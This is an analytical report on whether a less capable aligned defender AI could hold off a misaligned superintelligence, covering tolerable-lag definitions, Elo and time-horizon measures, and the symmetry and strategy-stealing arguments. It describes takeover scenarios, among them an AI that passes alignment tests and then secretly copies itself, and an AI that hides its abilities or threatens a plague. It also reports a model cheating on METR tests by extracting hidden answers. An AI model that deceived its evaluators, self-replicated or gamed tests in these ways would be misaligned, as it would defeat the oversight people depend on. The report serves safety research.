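# How far behind can an aligned defender AI be and still hold off a misaligned superintelligence?

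## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. It is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with human survival or with human control over the future. Most work on this danger is about how to avoid building a misaligned superintelligence, or how to build a superintelligence that shares human goals. A smaller body of work is about what could hold off a misaligned one if somebody builds it anyway. People seem unlikely to manage this unaided, so the usual proposal is an aligned defender AI, meaning one or more AI systems that reliably work to protect people and that people use against the misaligned one. This report calls the aligned AI the defender and the misaligned superintelligence the attacker.

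The defender may well be less capable than the misaligned AI. Informed people disagree about whether a less capable defender must lose, and about how far behind it can be without losing.

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable agent which plans strategically will tend to seek power by default, because power helps with most objectives. He contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A misaligned superintelligence would be trying, and it would work against whoever came to stop it, which is why we should expect a contest rather than an accident. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022. He described the first figure as highly unstable, and both are his considered judgement rather than measurements.

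### Why the defender may be behind

*The polarity problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, asks whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. It assumes that any power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with human-level competence across the board) can make itself more capable and will do so if nothing prevents it. On that assumption, a defender whose development begins a few months after the attacker's will face an opponent that has spent those months improving itself.

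The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Alignment tax* defines an alignment tax as the additional cost of making an AI aligned, relative to an unaligned one. This may mean worse performance, more money and researchers' time, or a later release. In the Alignment Forum's entry, also titled *Alignment tax*, the tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to a maximum, where aligning a system removes all its performance and the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The real tax is probably somewhere in between. Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, guesses that it will set companies back by more than three months. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one of its two endings, kills nearly everyone.

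Some of an aligned defender's disadvantage would not show up on any test of ability. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that a defender that obeys its owners has to stay within the law, because its owners answer to the courts. The attacker can copy itself onto any server it hacks and can hire people with stolen money. Legislatures could loosen the rules for defenders, but the looser rules might themselves threaten citizens.

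People can create the gap themselves. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a scenario exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players responded by unplugging AI servers around the world. The shutdown took a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players had switched off every system that might have competed with it. They largely agreed that they had lost. The outcome of such an exercise depends on what its participants think would happen, so it is evidence of little more than their expectations. But even without the exercise, it is plausible that a shutdown would miss the attacker and remove the AIs that could have defended against it.

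### Defeat, containment and survival

"Holding off" a superintelligence could mean at least three things. Defeating the attacker means destroying it or disabling it for good. Containing it means leaving it in existence without the means to do great harm. Surviving means avoiding irrecoverable loss, whatever happens to the attacker. Irrecoverable loss is close to what Carlsmith means by existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would count, and Carlsmith argues that the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems that people had lost control over would too. A ruined city or a year without electricity would be terrible but would not count.

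The same defences can meet one of these standards and fail another, and part of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Vitalik Buterin is over which standard counts as success. In an essay that Kokotajlo reposted and answered, Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that the superintelligence in AI 2027 could wipe out humanity as cleanly as the scenario describes. He doesn't promise people a clean victory either, but argues that a high probability of even partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. Kokotajlo accepts that countermeasures of this kind could prevent a sudden knockout blow, but denies that they would keep the attacker from winning the war that followed. He argues that a power grid that resists superintelligent hacking would do France little good if France also had to beat the robot armies of the United States and China.

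Containment depends heavily on noticing the attacker early. otto.barten and Martin invent a case in which an AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests, then plants spare copies of itself and gets into warehouse control systems. Security software detects odd encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor finds an unusual amount of computing power going into self-replication. Human operators, with AI tools to help them interpret the alarms, cut off the servers before LogiCore-7 can consolidate its position. None of those tools has to plan better than LogiCore-7 in general, which makes containment look feasible for a weaker side. However, the case favors the defenders because otto.barten and Martin gave the attacker detectable habits, whereas in the Washington exercise the AI had already gone into hiding.

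Containment also has to last indefinitely, because if it fails after ten years, it was only a delay. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries about an AGI whose owner tells it to hide, set up self-replicating factories (underground if need be) and improve itself until it has an attack that works.

The three aims can't be neatly ranked from survival as the easiest to defeat as the hardest, because a defender could defeat the misaligned AI without saving the people it was protecting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that humanity could end up as a "civilian casualty" of a long conflict between AI systems. This report defines tolerable lag in terms of survival because that is the aim people ultimately care about.

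### Capability, resources and head start

Capability lag is how far the defender's abilities fall short of the attacker's. It can be a length of time (a defender six months behind will be able to do in six months what the attacker can do now), a difference in rating points, or a ratio. Any single figure is a simplification, because a defender can trail the attacker in one domain and lead in another.

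Capability has to be defined separately from success, because otherwise the more capable side would win by definition. Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering, and he explicitly excludes broader notions such as "achieving objectives".

A side's resources are what it has besides ability: computing power, the number of copies it can run, money, territory, allies and legal authority. A resource advantage is a lead in these, and either side may hold it. otto.barten and Martin list things that a lawful defender might have and an outlaw might lack, including manpower, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Capability and resources sometimes overlap, since a side with more computing power can train a better system or let its existing one think for longer. The distinction still matters, because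 a defender that is worse at everything but runs on a thousand times as many machines is in a different position from one that also lacks resources.

A head start is time in which the defender can prepare before the attacker acts. The defender could use that time to repair software, install air filters against engineered diseases, or put monitors in data centres. It can have years to prepare even if it is behind in capability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead use "head start" for the lead of the front-runner that attacks first, which is the capability lag measured in time.

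### Tolerable lag

In his reply to Buterin, Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose. The researcher Tom Davidson answered that six months seemed fine, because the physical infrastructure for a takeover would take years to build. Neither specified a probability of survival, a time period or a stock of resources. They could both be right if Kokotajlo was requiring a 99% chance of survival and Davidson a 60% chance.

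Tolerable lag is the largest capability lag at which the chance of avoiding irrecoverable loss, over a stated period, stays above a stated bar, given the resources on each side and the defender's head start. In symbols:

L\* = the largest L for which P(no irrecoverable loss within T | L, R, H) ≥ b

L is the capability lag, T the period, R the resources of both sides, H the head start and b the bar. The definition assumes that the chance of survival falls as the lag grows, which seems safe if everything else stays fixed.

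A small example shows how much depends on b. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the attacker needs a time A to prepare and carry out its attack, the defender needs a time D to put up its defence, and the defender starts later by the lag L. The defence is ready in time if L + D is less than A, which means L must be less than A − D. Nobody would know A and D exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as random quantities with normal (bell-shaped) distributions. In one of their illustrations, A averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and D averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If these numbers are in days, A and D vary independently, and the lag is known, then A − D averages 27 days, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 days.

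With the bar at 50%, the tolerable lag is 27 days. With the bar at 99%, the defender must allow for unlucky cases by subtracting 2.33 standard deviations, which reduces the tolerable lag to between 19 and 20 days. If the attack time were harder to predict, with a standard deviation of 10 days instead of 3, the tolerable lag would still be 27 days at the 50% bar but would fall to less than 4 days at the 99% bar.

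The values are invented. In the model, any completed defence works, however clever the attack, and much of the dispute is over whether that is true. The effect of the bar does not depend on these details.

The length of the period has a similar effect. If each year carries the same independent risk, a 50% chance of lasting a decade requires about a 93% chance of getting through each year, and a 99% chance requires about 99.9%.

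### The Elo scale

Rating points are the most convenient unit for a gap in skill. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised his system for the United States Chess Federation, which introduced it in 1960, and the World Chess Federation followed in 1970. A player gains points for beating an opponent and loses them for losing, with larger changes for more surprising results. Only the difference between two ratings carries information, and only for players in the same pool. If the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, then for the weaker player:

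expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Gap in rating points | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

Each further 400 points divides the weaker player's odds by ten. For example, Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2882, and a rating of 2200 usually goes with the title of Candidate Master, held by strong tournament players. The formula gives the Candidate Master about 2% against Carlsen at his peak.

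An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. A score of 24% could come from 24 wins and 76 losses in a hundred games, or from 48 draws and 52 losses. For a defender whose aim is to survive, a draw is as good as a win, so the same 200-point gap could mean survival in 24% of contests or in 48%.

Tolerable lag can also be negative. If a single game with no draws and equal resources decided the outcome, a bar of 50% would require equal ratings, and a bar of 99% would require the defender to be about 800 points ahead.

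### The three answers in dispute

Parity means that the defender and attacker are equal, but some writers mean equal in the kinds of abilities they have, others in the level of those abilities, and others in total power, including resources. There are three competing positions.

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that a defender must have broadly all the capabilities of the AI it defends against, so weak AI cannot protect people from strong AI.

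An attacker that ignores the law and needs to win in only one decisive domain can beat a defender of equal ability, a danger that otto.barten and Martin stress.

Buterin thinks a stronger attacker may still fail if people harden the world in advance and have AI of their own that is only somewhat weaker.

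## Measuring how far one AI is behind another

Nobody can measure how far a defender would trail a misaligned superintelligence, because as far as anyone knows neither exists yet. The closest thing researchers measure is how far the best open-weight AI models lag behind the best closed ones, which several organisations track. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers. The two groups are not fighting each other, so the lag is no evidence about who would win a fight, but it gives an idea of how far apart leading AI systems currently are and how much the answer depends on the method.

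### Units and conversions

Time is the easiest unit to grasp. So far, a lag in months has meant the time the defender still needs to reach the attacker's present level, but we can only measure how long ago the leading AI was at the level the trailing AI has reached today. The two figures are equal only if the trailing AI improves as fast as the leading AI did.

Even the backward-looking version is ambiguous, because the best score moves in jumps. Suppose a closed model sets a record score of 150 in January, the next record is 156 in June, and an open model reaches 150 in July. The open model is six months behind if we count from the day a closed model first scored 150, and one month behind if we count from the last day 150 was the best score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts from the first day. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts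 from the last.

Epoch AI also measures lag in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. According to Epoch, the best score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is 8/14 of a year, or nearly seven months.

A third unit is the length of task that a model can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this unit mainly for software work and explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to those times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

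Time horizons have grown exponentially, so a lag in time converts into a ratio of horizons:

ratio = 2^(L/T)

The ratio of two AIs' horizons can be converted to a lag with the formula L = T × log₂(ratio), where L is the lag and T is the time the horizon takes to double.

In January 2026 METR estimated T at 89 days, counting only progress since 2024. A METR researcher's note from the same month (METR, 2026) gives six to seven months for the longer trend, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

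| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2 |
| 16 months | 44 | 16 | 4.9 |

The choice of doubling time, T, hardly affects the ratio when the lag is short. But at a lag of sixteen months, the ratio could be 5 or 44 depending on T, so anyone who quotes a ratio should also give the doubling time used to calculate it.

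We can convert between index points and horizons by comparing how fast each grows. If the index rises 14 points a year and horizons double three times a year, then one doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points, and an AI that is 8 points ahead has a horizon about 3.3 times as long. This works only while both trends last.

Computing power is the least satisfactory unit. We could define the lag as how many times more computing power the follower would need to match the leader, but that number changes as methods improve. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though it marks this figure as speculative. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later. By these estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing power but scored less than two points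 lower on Epoch's index, so the ratio of computing power is a poor measure of the gap in capability.

### Why twice the horizon is not twice the power

A time horizon measures how hard a task a model can manage, not how much work it can do, so a horizon double the defender's doesn't necessarily mean the attacker is twice as powerful. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people (or many copies of a model) could split them up. A defender with a short horizon could get through all of them by running many copies.

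Doubling a model's time horizon does not double what it can do without help. The METR note argues that a model which needs human intervention half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more labour.

How much a longer horizon helps depends on the task. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long, and compare a defender with a horizon of 8 hours and an attacker with a horizon of 16:

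| Length of task | Defender succeeds | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 89% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 67% |
| 64 hours | 11% | 20% |

If the attacker's plan depends on a one-hour task, its longer horizon gives it almost no advantage, because both sides can already do the task. If the plan depends on a 64-hour task, the longer horizon nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success, though the attacker would still probably fail. The steepness of the curve is invented here, whereas METR estimates it for each model. But whatever the steepness, a ratio of horizons is not a ratio of power, because it doesn't show which tasks would decide the contest.

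### Lags measured in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and recalculated the models' scores. If the open model beat an earlier closed model in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

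That test is generous. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), which is nearly seven months of progress at the yearly trend. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Depending on the method, then, the same gap is anywhere from four months to more than eight. If horizons double every four months, that is a factor of 2 to more than 4. People who disagree about whether a defender can survive being six months behind could easily just be measuring the lag differently.

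The true gap may also be larger than any of these figures. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. It also notes that the leading closed labs do not always release their best models. This second problem would be worse for a defender, because a misaligned AI would have its own reasons to hide its abilities.

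The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking only. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

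AISI then tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. One of its simulated corporate networks has about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than well-defended real ones.

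Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leading model could complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those a model four to seven months behind could. The ratio would be higher if the doubling time has since shortened, as the article's title suggests.

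AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other capabilities. The results also don't show how long open models will need to reach the current frontier. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer open model, was still significantly below the latest closed ones. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's counterpart.) A defender that is four months behind by the backward-looking measure could therefore still need a year to catch up.

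Time horizons ought to help here, since they measure ability in the same unit however far ahead the leader gets. But in May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

The uncertainty is already large below that limit. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That 13-fold range equals about fifteen months of progress if horizons double every four months. In March, METR (2026) added that using other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the same tasks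 tend to be hard for both, so the errors partly cancel.

Cheating caused a worse problem in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden answers. The Decoder reports that the model's horizon was either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The two estimates differ by a factor of 24, or about eighteen months of progress, and METR considered neither reliable.

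METR has since revised its tests, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives the new results. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A long conflict would presumably demand a lot of judgement, so researchers' best measurements may not cover the abilities that would matter most.

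### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that feeds it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The first is a plain interface that ARC Prize uses for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

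The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The model scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% in the first at maximum effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect for the company's earlier models.

A difference in harness is easy to mistake for a difference in ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison in which Astra scored 99.9% with a better harness and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the plain one. When both used the plain harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap was smaller but still huge.

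Researchers should hold the harness fixed when they compare two models, but to predict a contest they should give each side the best harness it could really have. The two methods might give quite different lags. A defender whose owners allow it only approved tools could lag by much more than its model does, and one with excellent software could lag by less.

### The case for a capability profile

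Even a perfectly accurate number for how far one AI is behind another can leave out what matters, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two defenders face the same attacker in four domains, and ability in each domain doubles every four months. The first defender is four months behind in every domain. The second is level with the attacker in three domains and sixteen months behind in the fourth. Both are four months behind on average, but if the attacker can choose where to fight, it can have twice the ability of the first defender and 16 times that of the second.

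Averaging the ratios instead of the months does not solve the problem. The ordinary average is 2 for the first defender and 4.75 for the second, which shows that they differ, but 4.75 is still far below the second defender's ratio of 16 in its weakest domain. A higher average also does not always mean that a defender is worse off. If the attacker had to win in all four domains, it would have to beat the second defender in three of them without any advantage. An average cannot capture this because it combines the domains, so a capability profile lists the lag in each one separately.

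In practice, the lag varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of four months overall, six to seven months in hacking and about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. The differences between skills within a single model can be much larger. METR found that time horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If these horizons double every four months, a model's visual computer use is about two years behind its programming.

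CAISI assesses models this way, with separate results for hacking, mathematics, software engineering, and science and knowledge. The list for a defender would need other entries, such as persuasion or biology, and many of those have no good test.

### The case for one number

A single index is still useful. Models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on others, so an overall score predicts much of what a model can do, even in untested domains. In Epoch's figures, for example, open models were four months behind overall. Someone who guessed the same lag for hacking and for furniture would have been wrong by about three months each time, a fairly small error by the standards of this subject.

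A single index is also less noisy because it pools many tests, whereas each entry in a profile rests on a few, as AISI found with its simulated networks. Twenty poorly measured entries could easily mislead more than one well-measured average, particularly if someone picks out the worst entry and treats it as accurate.

The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on the models companies have built so far, which they train in broadly similar ways. An attacker would have a reason to specialise in whatever the defender was bad at, and the correlation between domains would then no longer hold in the domains where the defender needed it.

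General capability also need not translate into each domain at the same rate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose that skill in a domain follows general capability along a curve with a floor and a ceiling, and their experiments with language models playing games fit this reasonably well in some cases. If g is general capability and s is skill in the domain, both in rating points, the curve is:

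- s = s₁ when g is below g₁ (the floor)
- s = s₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- s = s₂ when g is above g₂ (the ceiling)

Below g₁, a system can't do the task at all, just as a toddler can't play chess, and a slight increase in general capability doesn't help. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, extra capability adds no skill. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much more intelligent.

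Suppose a defender with a general rating of 1400 meets an attacker with 1800 in a domain where g₁ is 1000, g₂ is 1600 and α is 1.5. Without a ceiling, the general gap of 400 points would become 600 in the domain, and the Elo formula would give the defender an expected score of 3%. With the ceiling at g₂, the attacker gains nothing from its last 200 points, so the gap in the domain is 300 and the defender's expected score is 15%. If the defender improved to 1600, it would also reach the ceiling and would be level with the attacker in this domain, while still 200 points behind in general.

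The same general lag can therefore be harmless in one domain and fatal in another. If we knew the curve for each domain, we could calculate the whole profile from one overall number. But nobody knows where the ceilings are in the domains that would matter against a superintelligence, or whether all of those domains have one.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings assume that strength is transitive, so that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Something similar can happen between AI systems with different profiles. Suppose a contest goes to whichever system is better in two of these three domains:

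| System | Hacking | Persuasion | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on hacking and persuasion. B beats C on hacking and planning, and C beats A on persuasion and planning. All three have the same total. If each win is certain, the best Elo ratings can do is rate all three equally, which wrongly predicts a 50% chance of winning for every match.

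David Balduzzi and colleagues, in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), showed how to separate the two effects. Any table of head-to-head results, expressed as log-odds, splits into a transitive part, which ratings describe exactly, and a cyclic part, which no rating can describe. They found a cycle among real Go programs, in which one stripped-down version of AlphaGo beat a second, the second beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first.

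Whether a cycle matters depends on its size compared with the gap in ratings. If the defender is 400 points behind, the ratings predict an expected score of 9%. A match-up effect of 100 points in either direction would change that to 5% or 15%, so the ratings are still roughly right. If the defender is 100 points behind and the match-up effect is 300 points, its expected score could be 9% or 76%, so the ratings don't show which side is the favourite.

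Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), studied how common such cycles are at different levels of play. They picture a game as a spinning top, with strength as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat one another in cycles. It narrows towards the tip, because players close to perfection have few weaknesses left to exploit. They found this shape in nine two-player games.

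If a conflict with a misaligned AI had the same shape, a defender slightly behind could gain more from training against that attacker than from a few more months of general progress. A defender very far behind could not rely on a favourable match-up. But all nine games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and it is hard to know how much of this applies to a conflict that has neither.

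## What kind of parity a defender needs

A village locksmith and a master safe-breaker have the same kinds of ability, since both know how locks work and could open a front door. The safe-breaker has a higher level of ability, because only he could open a bank vault. But if the locksmith has a hundred colleagues and can call the police, the locksmith's side may still have more power in total.

A defender AI can match its attacker in kind, level or total power, and it can match it in any one of these without matching it in the others. Parity of kind means the defender has some skill in every domain where the attacker does. Parity of level means it is as good as the attacker in each of those domains. Parity of total power means its abilities and resources together can achieve as much as the attacker's. Some of the confusion about weaker defenders comes from people arguing for one type of parity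 and then concluding that the defender needs another.

### The symmetry thesis

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues for parity of kind, meaning that a defender needs broadly all the attacker's capabilities. The claim covers only defenders that have to protect people indefinitely and without harming humanity's potential. A weak defender might hold out for a year, or keep people safe by destroying every computer, without refuting the thesis. The defender may also need abilities that the attacker doesn't. For example, security services have to track suspects, which terrorists mostly don't need to do.

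One reason for the thesis is that attack and defence require the same model of the world. A hacker looking for a flaw and an engineer trying to fix it both have to know how operating systems and networks work. They also do much of the same searching, because a defender that must never fail has to find the flaws before the attacker does. A lopsided conflict also often contains smaller fights in which both sides need the same skills. An occupying army and a guerrilla force have different strategies, but when their soldiers meet in combat, both sides need marksmanship, tactics and coordination.

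These reasons show that the defender needs some skill in each domain, but they give little indication of how much. A mediocre defender would miss a flaw that only a brilliant hacker could understand, but a thousand mediocre defenders might find one that is merely well hidden.

Its author calls the thesis "not well argued for" and suspects it is too strong. The main doubt concerns general countermeasures, such as mathematically proving that a program is free of a whole class of flaws, which takes different skills from hacking. In the comments on the post, the author adds that causing a lethal pandemic and preventing one are different problems, so the claim that they need the same skills requires an argument. If good air filters would stop any airborne virus, a defender could install them without knowing how to design a virus.

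The post nevertheless concludes that we can't build weak AI to defend against strong AI. This doesn't follow from parity of kind, which rules out a defender that lacks a necessary ability but allows one that is worse than the attacker at everything. Suppose that causing a catastrophe takes a skill of at least 5 out of 10 in hacking, biology and persuasion, and that the attacker has 9 in all three while the defender has 6. The defender is well behind, but it has every ability needed to cause a catastrophe, so it satisfies the thesis. A specialist with 10 in hacking and 0 in biology would not.

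The conclusion would follow from a stronger claim in the same post, that the defender must be able to do all the damage the attacker could do with the same resources. That claim comes close to requiring parity of level, but none of the reasons above supports it, and the post also says the defender's level might be lower than the attacker's.

Even the weaker version implies the post's main point, that people can't avoid the alignment problem by building only harmless AIs. A defender that could cause a catastrophe is dangerous if it turns out to be misaligned.

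### Copying the attacker's strategy

According to its author, the symmetry thesis gives a lower bound on the capabilities a defender needs, and the strategy-stealing argument gives an upper bound. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

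Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a looser version of this idea to AI. The argument, which he credits to Jessica Taylor, runs as follows:

1. A misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control 99%.
2. For any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence.
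3. Humans can therefore divide into 99 groups, each as effective at gaining influence as the AI.
4. By symmetry, each of the hundred parties can expect 1% of the influence.
5. So humans can expect to keep 99%.

Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The second premise, the strategy-stealing assumption, is most plausible for strategies that consist of gathering resources. For example, an aligned AI could make money in the same way as a misaligned one, but pay it into a different bank account.

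The strategy-stealing argument relies on the claim that each human group is as effective as the AI. People without comparable AI could hardly be as effective as a superintelligence, so the argument assumes that the defender is about as competent as the attacker for its size. A commenter on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* likewise says that strategy-stealing assumes what the symmetry thesis is meant to establish. The argument therefore can't show that a less capable defender would hold off the attacker.

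We can roughly estimate the effect of unequal competence by assuming that influence is divided in proportion to resources multiplied by effectiveness. An AI that is k times as effective as a human group with the same resources can expect a k/(99 + k) share of influence if it starts with 1% of resources, and k/(9 + k) if it starts with 10%.

| AI's effectiveness relative to an equal-sized human group | AI's expected share if it starts with 1% | AI's expected share if it starts with 10% |
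|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 99 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Humans can be ten times less effective and still keep most of the influence if they have 99% of the resources, but not if they have 90%.

The table applies the AI's advantage only once. If greater competence makes the AI's resources grow faster than humanity's, the advantage compounds, and no initial majority is large enough to last indefinitely. For example, if humanity's resources double every twelve months and the AI's double every eight, an AI that starts with 1% of the total overtakes humanity after about thirteen years. Starting with 99.5% instead of 99% would give humanity only two more years.

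*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model where people depend on the resources AIs give them. AIs grow in proportion to what they keep, so the generous ones grow more slowly. If even one AI with some resources cares too little about people, the human share eventually falls until people are no better off than they were before AI, and possibly worse off.

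Both calculations assume that people don't interfere with the AI as it grows. Christiano points out that a large majority doesn't have to rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something bad. Thirteen years would give people a long time to do that, if they knew about the AI.

### How strategy-stealing can fail

Humans could have the same expected share of influence but different chances of survival. An expected share of 99% could mean that they were certain to keep 99% of the influence, or that they had a 99% chance of keeping everything and a 1% chance of extinction. Even in the first case, an AI with 1% of the resources might be able to kill everyone.

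Christiano discusses eleven ways strategy-stealing could fail. He thinks the most important is that people might learn to build capable AIs but not aligned ones, in which case there would be no defender.

Humans have more to lose than a misaligned AI, which causes the most worrying of the other failures for a defender that has to keep people alive. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people can't threaten it with the same thing, though they might be able to threaten the infrastructure it runs on. If the defender does whatever its owners want, the attacker can manipulate the owners. People could protect themselves by strictly limiting their contact with others, but many would refuse. A party with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything. Christiano has no strong view on how serious this last problem is, but could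 imagine it being "a big deal". He worries less about AIs that are merely reckless, because he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

Other failures arise because people want many things besides influence over the distant future. Christiano suggests that if humans devote only a tenth of their resources to gaining that influence and the AI devotes everything, the AI could end up with 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Being ten times as effective would give the AI about the same advantage. AIs with simple, explicit goals might also form coalitions more easily than people do.

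Even without a misaligned AI, the influence could end up serving values that people today don't share. Values change over generations, some ideologies are easier to spread than others, and institutions can develop aims of their own. Christiano also mentions that our civilisation might have influence through computer simulations of it, but he doesn't think this clearly invalidates the argument.

He concludes that strategy-stealing isn't really true but is close enough that we can act as if it were. That seems reasonable if the question is how the long-run future will be divided, since losing a tenth of it would be bad but not a disaster. It is much less reassuring about survival, because a plague would be just as lethal even if the defenders controlled 99% of the world's resources.

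In the comments, Wei Dai doubts that an aligned AI could copy a strategy its owners don't understand. A corrigible AI, meaning one that accepts correction and defers to its user, will go along with the user's mistakes, and a misaligned AI can exploit them. Wei Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may realise that your opponent is gaining a better position, but you can't stop this unless you hand all your decisions to an AI of your own that plays to win.

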